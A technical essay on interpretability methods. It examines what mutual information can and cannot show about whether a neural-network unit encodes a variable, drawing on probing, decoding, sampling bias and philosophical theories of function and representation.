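# Mutual Information and the Functions of Network Units: When Does a Unit Encode a Variable?

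## What is claimed when a unit is said to encode a variable?

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 as a tool for communications engineering. Neuroscientists later used it to study how much a neuron's firing depends on what an animal sees or hears, and researchers now also apply it to parts of artificial neural networks. In both fields, researchers tend to go from a high value to the stronger claim that the neuron *encodes* an object, place or category. That claim needs more evidence than a high value provides, and how much more depends on what "encodes" means.

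Suppose that a researcher shows a language model 500 true statements and 500 false ones, and records the activity of one component. The component is active on 450 of the true statements and 50 of the false ones. Its activity correlates with truth, but this is not enough to show that it encodes truth. It might be responding to a confident writing style that happened to be more common among the true statements. Or it might track truth very well while nothing later in the model depends on it.

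Published work often uses "represent" and "encode" loosely. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) measured the mutual information between single neurons in image classifiers and the class of the image. This rose towards the deeper layers, which the paper took to mean that neurons there "may represent features that are informative about a set of classes". Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched a model of medical tables for neurons with high mutual information with diagnoses, and write that one of them "may potentially encode" signs of a chest injury. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) is more careful. It scores each neuron of a spiking network (one whose neurons send brief pulses, as biological neurons do) by its mutual information with the image class, and calls the result the neuron's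 "informativeness". That word only describes the measurement, whereas "represent" and "encode" add a further claim, even when qualified by "may".

### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about its value. For a variable s with possible values s₁, s₂ and so on, which occur with probabilities p(s₁), p(s₂) and so on:

H(s) = −Σᵢ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

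Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A biased coin has less entropy because its outcome is easier to guess. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

*Conditional entropy*, H(s|r), is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, for someone who knows the value of a second variable r:

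H(s|r) = −Σⱼ p(rⱼ) Σᵢ p(sᵢ|rⱼ) log₂ p(sᵢ|rⱼ)

*Mutual information*, written I, is the difference that knowing r makes:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) = H(r) − H(r|s)

Now let s be the truth of a statement and r the activity of the component in the language model, and treat the counts above as the real probabilities. True and false statements are equally common, so H(s) is 1 bit. If the component is active, the statement is true with probability 0.9. If it is silent, the statement is false with probability 0.9. In either case the remaining uncertainty is that of the biased coin:

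H(s|r) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

I(s;r) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Agreement of 90% therefore gives only a little over half of the available bit, which is less than most people who are used to thinking in terms of accuracy would expect.

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent. It is symmetric, meaning that the component's activity reduces uncertainty about truth by as much as truth reduces uncertainty about the activity. It also detects relationships of any shape. If a neuron fires strongly for very small and very large objects and weakly for those in between, the ordinary correlation between size and firing can be zero while the mutual information is high. This generality is much of its appeal to people who do not yet know what kind of code they are looking for.

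### Units, and the tools for studying them

A *unit* is any single component whose activity researchers can measure, such as a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a feature from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Knauer and Rodner explain that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so concepts end up spread over many neurons that each take part in many concepts.

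A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable, such as the truth of a statement, from a network's internal activity. Researchers use probes and mutual information only to observe the network, but they can also intervene on it in two ways. In *ablation*, they remove a unit's contribution and see what changes. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (2022) describes the usual check on a neuron's importance as removing it and measuring the drop in classification performance. In *activation patching*, they replace a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, a researcher could run the language model on a false statement while holding the truth unit at the value it had on a true one, and see whether the model answers as if the statement were true.

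### Four dimensions of representation

Neuroscientists have talked about representation for decades without agreeing on what counts as evidence for it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into four kinds, called sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In the paper's notation, s is the feature of interest, n is other features, r is the neural response and b is behaviour. In its running example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, where s is ripeness and n includes colour.

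*Sensitivity* is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes:

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

The division matters because a raw number of bits is hard to interpret. For a true-or-false label, 0.531 bits is over half of the total information, while for the roll of a die it is about a fifth. For the truth unit, sensitivity is 0.531 / 1 = 0.531.

*Specificity* divides the same mutual information by the entropy of the response, and so gives the share of the response's variability that the feature explains:

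Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

The truth unit is active half the time, so H(r) is also 1 bit and specificity is again 0.531. The two numbers need not match. Suppose that the unit had four levels of activity, two that count as active and two as silent, and that the length of the sentence, long or short with equal probability, decided which level of each pair occurred. Then H(r) would be 2 bits. Sensitivity to truth would stay at 0.531, but specificity would fall to about 0.27, because half of the unit's variability would now have to do with length. (Neither term has its medical meaning here. In the sense that doctors use for diagnostic tests, the original truth unit has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9.)

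*Invariance* concerns the other features. A response that represents s is invariant to n if, once s is fixed, n makes no further difference to it:

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Here I(n;r|s) is the mutual information between n and r when s is already known. The truth unit's invariance depends on the 10% of statements where activity and truth disagree. If those disagreements are random noise, no other feature explains them and invariance is 1. Suppose instead that they occur on exactly the statements that contain the word "not", which make up a tenth of the true statements and a tenth of the false ones. The unit is inactive on "Paris is not in Italy", which is true, and active on "Paris is not in France", which is false. Then negation explains all of the remaining variability, so I(n;r|s) equals H(r|s), which is 0.469 bits, and invariance to negation is 0. In this case the unit perfectly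 detects whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed, which is a different variable from truth. Its mutual information with truth is 0.531 bits in both cases.

Pohl and colleagues also define conditional versions of the first two measures, for instance I(s;r|n) / H(s|n) for sensitivity with n held fixed. In their apple example, red apples tend to be ripe, so a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. When ripe and unripe apples of the same colour are compared, the conditional sensitivity to ripeness drops to zero. For the unit that negation disrupts, conditional sensitivity rises to 1, because the truth of the sentence can be recovered from the unit without error once it is known whether the sentence contains a "not". Both results depend on which other features the researcher thought to include.

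*Functionality* has no such formula. A response is functional if the information in it has a causal effect on later processing. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that receives spillover activity from the area that represents an apple's ripeness. The spillover shares information with both the apple and the decision to eat it, but doesn't affect that decision. The best evidence of functionality comes from interventions that change the response without changing the stimulus. In a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, electrically stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion biased monkeys' reports towards that direction.

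Pohl and colleagues set no threshold for any of the four properties, and they do not rank one region of the space above another. In their scheme, 0.531 bits of mutual information is directly relevant to sensitivity and specificity, but it provides little information about invariance and does not settle functionality.

### Carried, decodable, used

"Encodes" can mean that a unit *carries* information about a variable, in the sense that their mutual information is above zero, whether or not anything depends on that information. This is a very weak claim. Information about a stimulus cannot increase along a causal chain (the data processing inequality), so if a chain runs from the retina to later visual areas, the retina carries at least as much information about whether a face is present as any later area does, though few people would say that it encodes faces.

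A stronger reading is that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a stated kind of decoder can recover the variable from the activity. The result depends on the kind of decoder. One that can only apply a single threshold will fail on the neuron that fires for very small and very large objects, although the information is there. A decoder's performance therefore sets a lower bound on sensitivity. Success above chance on fresh data shows that there is information, but failure may reflect the decoder's limits. Many researchers use only linear decoders because a single downstream neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, so the brain could perhaps recover whatever a linear decoder can. This doesn't show that the brain does recover it, and the inference from decodable to represented is known in neuroscience as the decoder's dictum.

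The third reading is that the network *uses* the information, meaning that changing it in the unit changes later processing or output in the way that the variable predicts. The last condition is needed because a unit can affect the output without the network using its information. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, imagines covering a hole in a wall with a picture of a black horse. Removing the picture would expose the hole, but a picture of a white cow would have covered it just as well, so what the picture shows is irrelevant to its function. Similarly, removing a unit might damage a network's output because later layers need some steady level of input from it, even if they don't depend on the variable it tracks.

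### Two senses of "function"

To say that a unit's *role* in the network is to represent truth goes beyond all this, because a role is a function. Philosophers of biology distinguish two main senses of function, and the distinction also applies to network units.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties the function of a part to an explanation of what the whole system can do. A part has the function of doing something, relative to an analysis of a capacity of the system, if the analysis is adequate and relies on the part's ability to do it. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and wastes. The heart's noise can also help to explain the body's "circulatory noise", but Cummins thinks that this explanation has little point because the parts do much the same sort of thing as the whole and their organisation explains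 nothing further.

Functions in this sense exist only relative to a choice of capacity. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, adds that the analyst must also specify the inputs and background conditions. Her example is a washing machine, which cleans clothes but also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Its physical structure doesn't determine which of these effects an analysis should explain. Similarly, a truth unit in a language model may contribute to the model's capacity to answer quiz questions but contribute nothing when the model writes fiction.

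Millikan defines an item's *proper function* by its history. Roughly, it is an effect that the item's ancestors had and that helps explain why items of that kind kept being reproduced in preference to others. An item can therefore have a proper function that it fails to perform, as a deaf ear still has the proper function of enabling hearing. In an analysis of the water cycle, clouds have the Cummins function of producing rain, but a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned. Millikan's main complaint against accounts that leave history out, made in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, is that they cannot deal adequately with things that are unable to perform their functions. Some philosophers reply that Cummins's approach can account for dysfunction. Millikan regards the two notions as equally legitimate, with Cummins functions explaining how a system works and proper functions explaining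 why its parts are there.

Artificial neurons do not reproduce, but learning from feedback can play the role of selection, since training keeps changes to the network that reduce its errors. On this view, a unit has the function of tracking truth if training shaped it *because* tracking truth improved the output. This is harder to show than that the unit contributes to a present capacity, because training usually adjusts many connections at once, and a unit's response to truth could be a by-product of changes that reduced errors for other reasons. Ablating the unit in the finished network gives evidence about what it contributes now, but only indirect evidence about why training shaped it that way.

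### Carrying information and representing

For the philosopher Fred Dretske, the possibility of error also separates representing from merely carrying information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines carrying information strictly. A signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and lower without the signal. Dretske argues that a lower threshold would break the link between information and knowledge, because someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know from that alone that the ball is red. A lower threshold would also let information be lost gradually along a chain of copies, even if each copy met the threshold.

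By this standard, the truth unit never carries the information that a given statement is true, because the probability only reaches 0.9. It still has 0.531 bits of mutual information. These results are consistent because Shannon's quantity is an average over all cases, while Dretske's standard concerns the content of a single signal. Work on neurons and networks almost always uses the weaker, statistical notion. But in Dretske's stricter sense, information cannot be false, so nothing can carry the information that a statement is true if the statement is false.

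Representations can be false, so representing something must involve more than carrying information about it. For Dretske, a representation also has the role of carrying that information. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to indicate water, and a misplaced patch of blue still means water even though there is none at that spot. Neural structures acquire such roles through learning. If a child who has learned to pick out birds calls an aeroplane a bird, the child has activated a structure that developed to respond to birds, and so has misrepresented the aeroplane. Dretske's view belongs to a family that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes as making what a representation represents depend on the functions of the systems that use or produce it.

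The statistical and representational descriptions of the truth unit differ in how they treat the 100 statements where it disagrees with the label. In purely statistical terms, these disagreements only lower the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.531. On a representational description, the unit is *wrong* about those statements, and a researcher who says so needs a reason to think the unit is supposed to track truth.

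Finding that ground is difficult. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, considers a rat that has learned to press a bar when a light comes on, because pressing then delivers food. Some state in the rat's brain now occurs when the light is on and causes the pressing. The state correlates with the light, with the closing of a switch, and with the fact that pressing the bar will produce food, and Stich sees no way to decide which of these it has the function of indicating. Dretske had partly answered a similar problem. A child who learns the word "water" has not learned to detect oxygen, although all water contains it, and one can check this by presenting things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust. Tests of that kind can show which property a state responds to, including whether the truth unit flips on negated sentences. They seem less able to settle Stich's question. If the light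 comes on while the food dispenser is empty, the rat will still press, and the experiment doesn't determine whether its brain state correctly indicated the light or incorrectly indicated that pressing would produce food.

### The inference, written out

Someone who concludes that a unit encodes a variable because the two have high mutual information relies on premises that usually go unstated. The full argument, starting from the measurement, is as follows.

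Measurement: in a sample of data, the mutual information between unit r and variable s is high.

1. The estimate is accurate. The value computed from a limited number of observations is close to the value that the true probabilities would give.
2. It exceeds chance. The value is higher than one would find with no real relation between r and s, or in a network that had learned nothing, after allowing for how many units and variables the researcher searched.
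3. It concerns this variable and this unit. No other feature that varies along with s accounts for the result, and the information belongs to r in particular and is not just a share of what many units carry together.
4. The network uses it. Changing the information in r changes later processing or output in the way that s predicts.

Conclusion (the *encoding claim*): the role of r in the network is to represent s.

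## What can mutual information not show, even when it is known exactly?

Even if a researcher has unlimited data, so that premise 1 holds and the mutual information between a unit and a variable is known exactly, most of the encoding claim remains unsettled. Shannon wanted to know how much a channel can transmit, regardless of what the message means or how hard it is to decode. Four properties of mutual information suit that purpose but cause problems when the goal is to learn what a unit does.

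### It has no causal direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two units drives the other, and it also cannot show whether either does. Suppose that units A and B are each active on half of all inputs and agree on 90% of them, which gives 0.531 bits, as with the truth unit. A might drive B through a noisy connection that flips the state 10% of the time, or B might drive A through such a connection. Or an earlier unit might drive both, with each independently miscopying its state about 5.3% of the time. A and B would then disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens on 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 10%, of inputs. All three circuits produce the same joint probabilities for A and B, so no statistic computed from those probabilities can distinguish them. A researcher can test whether A drives B by forcing A on, since B responds only if A drives it.

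If we know from the wiring that a network has no feedback, we can rule out a later unit driving an earlier one, but we cannot rule out a common cause of both.

### Recoding leaves it unchanged

For any invertible function g, which gives different outputs for different inputs,

I(s;r) = I(s;g(r))

Suppose a unit has eight equally common levels of activity, numbered 0 to 7, and a statement is true exactly when the level is 4 or more. The unit carries 1 bit about whether the statement is true, and a decoder with a single threshold recovers it perfectly. If the levels are renumbered so that odd levels mean true and even levels mean false, the unit still carries 1 bit, because each level still determines whether the statement is true, but the best single threshold is right only 62.5% of the time.

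A decoder could easily handle eight levels. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme case in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they look like noise to everyone else.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, rely on this invariance to compare whole layers of different networks, but they acknowledge that because of it, mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They also treat two layers as equivalent if an invertible function relates them, "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input". So the information in a layer only weakly constrains what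 any single unit in it does.

### Later layers never carry more than the input

In symbols, the data-processing inequality is that if s affects r₂ only through r₁, then I(s;r₁) ≥ I(s;r₂). To see why, count the information that r₁ and r₂ jointly carry about s, starting with either one:

I(s;r₁) + I(s;r₂|r₁) = I(s;r₂) + I(s;r₁|r₂)

The second term on the left is zero, because r₂ adds no information about s once r₁ is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(s;r₁) is at least as large as I(s;r₂).

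In a network, this means that no layer carries more information about a variable than the input does. If the facts are fixed, the text of a statement determines whether it is true, so the raw text carries the full 1 bit about truth. The truth unit carries 0.531 bits. The text therefore scores higher than the unit, and whatever the model did to relate the words to facts adds nothing to the unit's score.

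Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out what this means for probing. They propose that the job of a probe is to estimate the mutual information between a language model's activity and a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech. Any probe q provides a lower bound:

I(s;r) ≥ H(s) − H_q(s|r)

Here H_q(s|r) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Better predictions make the bound tighter, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Many had recommended simple probes instead, because they worried that a complex probe might learn the task by itself.

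Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT, a language model from 2018, never produces the same activity for two different sentences. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the activity, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions. Under this assumption, researchers know before training any probe that BERT's activity carries exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

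Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. In theory, BERT's activity carries at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone, since one can recover the word from the activity. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In Turkish, the gap was 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

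The inequality also applies at the output. A language model can answer a question by scoring each candidate answer and choosing the one with the highest score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a case where the model always chooses the same candidate, even though another candidate's score determines exactly which answer is correct. A probe on an earlier layer would beat the model's answers here, but this wouldn't show that information was lost between that layer and the scores, because it is lost only when the model chooses the highest score.

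### It depends on which inputs the researcher samples

Consider a unit that perfectly signals an event that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. It is active whenever the event occurs and never otherwise. Its mutual information with the event equals the event's entropy:

H(s) = −0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 = 0.00133 + 0.00014 = 0.00147 bits

No unit could carry more information than this about the event on these inputs. On a test set where half the inputs contain the event, the same unit carries 1 bit.

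This matters for anyone who searches many units and many labels and ranks the pairs by raw information. A unit that agrees with some evenly split label on 52.5% of inputs, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, carries 0.0018 bits. It therefore ranks above the perfect detector. Dividing by H(s), which gives the sensitivity of Pohl and colleagues, repairs this: the detector scores 1 and the other unit 0.0018. (Normalising makes no difference to a ranking of units for a single variable, because it divides every score by the same number.)

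But it does not make the score independent of the sample. Suppose the detector also gives false alarms on 1% of inputs without the event. Its sensitivity on the natural inputs drops to 0.45, since about 99 of every 100 activations are now false alarms. On the balanced set it is 0.96. Both figures are correct. The lower one measures how much someone would learn about the event by watching the unit in ordinary operation, and the higher one measures how well the unit separates two equally common kinds of input. A paper that gives only one should at least give the proportion of inputs that contain the event.

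### Continuous activity and infinite information

Most artificial networks are deterministic, so the same input x always produces the same activity r. H(r|x) is then zero, and I(x;r) equals H(r). If the input and the activity both vary continuously, H(r) is typically infinite, because specifying a continuous value exactly takes infinitely many digits.

Researchers usually get a finite value by *binning*, or dividing the range of activity into intervals and recording only which interval the activity falls in. For activity spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result depends only on the number of equal bins. Thirty bins give log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, a thousand give 10.0 bits, and each further doubling of the number of bins adds one bit.

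Continuous activity also causes a problem when the variable is a yes-or-no label, about which a unit can carry at most 1 bit. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that most networks map the distinct inputs in a dataset to distinct activity. Suppose this holds even for the single truth unit, so that its activity differs at least slightly on each of the 1,000 statements. An ideal decoder could then look up each value in a list, and the unit would carry the full 1 bit about truth. It would also carry full information about any other division of the 1,000 statements, including one made by tossing coins. The earlier figure of 0.531 bits came from recording only whether the unit was active or silent, which is binning with two bins.

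### The information-plane dispute

Binning was also at the centre of a long dispute about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to classify 4,096 input patterns and sorted each neuron's activity into 30 bins. They then plotted each layer on the *information plane*, whose axes are the layer's mutual information with the input and with the correct label. They reported that the information about the label rose quickly in a first phase of training, and that the information about the input fell slowly in a second phase, which took up most of the training. They called this fall compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks do well on data they have not seen.

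Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result, then changed only the function that turns a neuron's summed input into its activity. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the layers that used ReLU.

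Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a model that has a single hidden neuron. As the weight on its input grows, tanh pushes more of the activity into the two outermost bins. The binned information first rises and then falls to about 1 bit, while the true information is infinite throughout. ReLU has no upper limit, so its binned information keeps rising. They also found that networks could compress without generalising to new data, or the reverse, and they describe linear networks that compute exactly the same outputs from the same inputs but differ in their measured information.

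In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that the rises and falls in the earlier plots were systematic estimation errors. In deterministic networks with functions like tanh, the true information about the input is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input is discrete, the information equals the input's entropy, which training doesn't change. For the original 4,096 patterns the entropy is 12 bits, and the curves approached this value as Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller. The binned estimates had tracked clustering, because inputs of the same class come to produce similar activity during training and so fall into the same bins.

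Later work gave further evidence that the estimator matters. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted the bins to the distribution of activity and found that fixed bins had understated compression in ReLU networks. Geiger reviewed twenty studies and concluded that the compression they reported often fits a geometric explanation, in which activity shrinks or clusters. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

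One way to avoid this problem is to study networks whose activity is discrete. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, trained networks that compute with very low-precision activity, so their information is finite and well defined. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose neurons are either on or off. They restricted most of their analysis to layers of about ten neurons or fewer, because limited data distorts the estimates for larger layers. Compression was common, but it had no consistent relation to performance. The rank correlation between the information a layer kept about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and the architecture. Compression therefore no longer looks like a general explanation of why networks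 generalise.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) nevertheless revive the idea for language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They report the same two phases in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Across several model families, they also find that models closer to the theoretical optimum for compression do better on benchmarks. Their estimator ignores the length of each activity vector and softly assigns its direction to a set of random reference points. This is a smoothed form of binning, so the argument of Goldfeld and colleagues probably applies to it. The correlation with benchmark scores could be real and useful even if the estimator measures how activity clusters and not how much information the model has lost.

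### Information for a limited decoder

Several of these problems arise because mutual information assumes an ideal decoder. Xu and colleagues replace it with a decoder from a stated class V, such as all linear decoders. Their *V-information* is the amount by which the activity improves the predictions of the best decoder in the class:

I_V(r→s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

H_V(s|r) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(s|r) that any decoder f in V can achieve, where f(s|r) is the probability f gives to the correct value of s after seeing r. H_V(s) is the lowest average that decoders in V can achieve without seeing r. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, V-information is the share of variance in s that a linear regression on r explains, multiplied by a constant.

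For the same unit with eight levels, let V contain the decoders that use one threshold and give one probability on each side of it. When levels 4 to 7 mean true, V-information is 1 bit. When the odd levels mean true, the best decoder in V separates one end level from the rest, for instance level 0. At level 0 the statement is certainly false. Of the other seven levels, four mean true and three mean false, which leaves 0.985 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 0.985 = 0.862 bits, so V-information is 1 − 0.862 = 0.138 bits.

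A later layer could put the levels back in order, which would raise V-information from 0.138 bits to 1 bit while mutual information stayed at 1 bit. V-information can increase because V limits the decoder but not the earlier processing. This fits how people usually describe deep networks. A linear decoder would get little information about a statement's truth from its raw text, but it may get much more from a middle layer of a model that has related the text to facts.

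V-information also depends on direction, since s may be easy to predict from r when r is hard to predict from s. This difference in predictability does not show which one causes the other. V-information still depends on the sample of inputs.

Whether r carries information about s depends only on their joint distribution, but whether s is decodable from r also depends on a class of decoders and a standard of success. Su and Zhang (2026) define the two this way in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, although they use "encoding" for carrying information, and they give an example in which decodability depends on the standard of success. Let M be a number from a normal distribution with mean 0, and let r be M². Since r narrows M down to two values, it carries infinite information about M. (Su and Zhang mistakenly calculate a finite amount, but this doesn't affect their argument.) Yet given r, M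 and −M are equally likely, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is always 0, and no decoder, however powerful, can do better by that standard than someone who has never seen r. If the task were to estimate the size of M without its sign, a decoder could get it exactly right.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take a different approach to ease of extraction, which charges the probe for its complexity. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activity on n examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In their *online code*, she sends the first small block of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With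 K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activity)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. If the labels have a simple relation to the activity, the probe picks it up early and the code is short. An alternative, the *variational code*, charges directly for describing the probe's weights.

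Accuracy can hide this difference almost completely. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, another language model from 2018, to predict either real part-of-speech tags or random tags, where each word kept the same random tag in every context. In one layer, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. In the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was longer (302 kilobits against 173). The probe could memorise a random tag for each word, but only after seeing a great deal of data.

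### Who chooses the decoder?

The conclusion now depends on the choice of V. The unit with interleaved levels has 0.138 bits if V allows one threshold and 1 bit if it allows seven, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. A researcher who wants to find a variable in a network can enlarge V until the variable appears. Description length reduces the problem, and Voita and Titov found their results stable across ten probe settings, but Alice and Bob still have to agree on a kind of probe and a way of training it.

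One response is to use several classes of decoder and compare the results. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well decoders could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image classifiers. When the layer reduced the number of dimensions, wider decoders kept recovering more, so Spiridonov et al. treat each score as a lower bound. Comparisons between trained and random layers were more stable than the scores. The linear decoder and the widest one gave the same answer in 18 of 20 cases about whether a trained layer preserved more or less than a random one.

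Another response is to choose the class of decoders that matches how the network itself reads the activity. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies models that process both speech and text, uses linear decoders because the models' final step, from activity to word scores, is linear. This is a good reason near the output, but a weaker one in the middle of a network, because the layers that follow are not linear and may be able to read what a linear decoder cannot.

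Later layers may even be able to use information that more flexible decoders miss. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, vectors taken from the model's activity steered its output even though three kinds of decoder, including a small neural network, failed to recover the answer. The right class of decoders for an encoding claim is the one that describes what later layers can do with the unit's activity, and identifying it takes experiments on the network itself.

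## How much does limited data inflate the estimate?

The calculations so far have used the true probabilities, but a researcher has only a sample. The simplest approach is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The resulting *plug-in estimate* is usually too high. This systematic error is called the *limited-sampling bias*. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) warn in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* that it is often about as large as the information researchers want to measure.

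### Why chance looks like information

Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a unit is active on each input, so its activity carries no information about whether a statement is true. If we test the unit on two true statements and two false ones, there are 16 equally likely outcomes. In six of them, the unit is active on as many true statements as false ones, and the plug-in estimate is 0 bits. In two, it is active on exactly the true statements or exactly the false ones, and the estimate is 1 bit. In the other eight, it is active on one or three of the four statements, and the estimate is 0.311 bits. The average estimate is 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 0.311 = 0.28 bits.

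Mutual information computed from a table of frequencies is never negative, so there are no negative estimates to offset the ones that are too high. Averaging over many similar units therefore doesn't remove the inflation.

For larger samples there is a simple formula. The entropy of the response is a sum of terms −p log₂ p, one for each possible response. This function curves downwards, so when an observed frequency scatters around the true p, the average of the computed terms falls below the true term. To first order, the shortfall is half the curvature, which is 1/(p ln 2), times the variance of the frequency, which is p(1 − p)/N:

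½ × 1/(p ln 2) × p(1 − p)/N = (1 − p)/(2N ln 2)

The probabilities of the R possible responses add up to 1, so the shortfalls add up to (R − 1)/(2N ln 2). The plug-in estimate of H(r) is too low by this amount. The estimate of H(r|s) is too low by more, because the researcher has to estimate a separate set of response probabilities for each value of s, each from only some of the samples. Since I(s;r) = H(r) − H(r|s), the larger shortfall wins and the information comes out too high:

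bias = [Σₛ (Rₛ − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits

Here N is the total number of samples, R is the number of different responses the unit can give, and Rₛ is the number it can give when the variable has the value s. The sum runs over all the values s, and ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result to bits. The formula goes back to George Miller in 1955 and to Panzeri and Treves in 1996.

Suppose that a researcher sorts the activity of a useless unit into 20 bins and compares it with a balanced true-or-false label on 200 samples. All 20 bins can occur with either label, so R and both values of Rₛ are 20:

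bias = (19 + 19 − 19) / (2 × 200 × ln 2) = 19 / (400 ln 2) ≈ 0.069 bits

A unit that really agreed with the label on 65% of inputs would carry the same amount. The error grows in proportion to R − 1 and shrinks in proportion to N, as these values for a useless unit and a two-valued label show:

| Bins | 200 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 bits | 0.0007 bits | 0.00007 bits |
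| 5 | 0.014 bits | 0.003 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 20 | 0.069 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| 100 | 0.36 bits | 0.071 bits | 0.007 bits |

The truth unit had two bins and 1,000 statements, so this error barely affects its 0.531 bits. The error grows with the number of label categories. With ten categories instead of two, the useless unit with 20 bins and 200 samples would appear to carry 0.62 bits. Rare labels also inflate the sensitivity, because the bias stays about the same while the label's entropy shrinks. If only 1% of inputs have the property of interest, the label's entropy is 0.081 bits, and a useless unit with 20 bins and 1,000 samples gets a sensitivity of about 0.17.

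The formula also shows why the bias can distort comparisons between codes. There are many more possible patterns of spike times than spike counts, so R is larger for timing than for counting. Ince and colleagues point out that a researcher who ignores the bias can conclude that timing matters when it doesn't. The same problem would arise in comparing a finely binned unit with a coarsely binned one, or a pair of units with a single unit.

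The formula assumes that every possible response occurs many times. With too few samples, it can underestimate the error. For the unit tested on four statements, it gives 0.18 bits, but the true average error is 0.28 bits. For 100 bins and 200 samples, it gives 0.36 bits, but the true average is a little over 0.4 bits.

### Correcting the estimate

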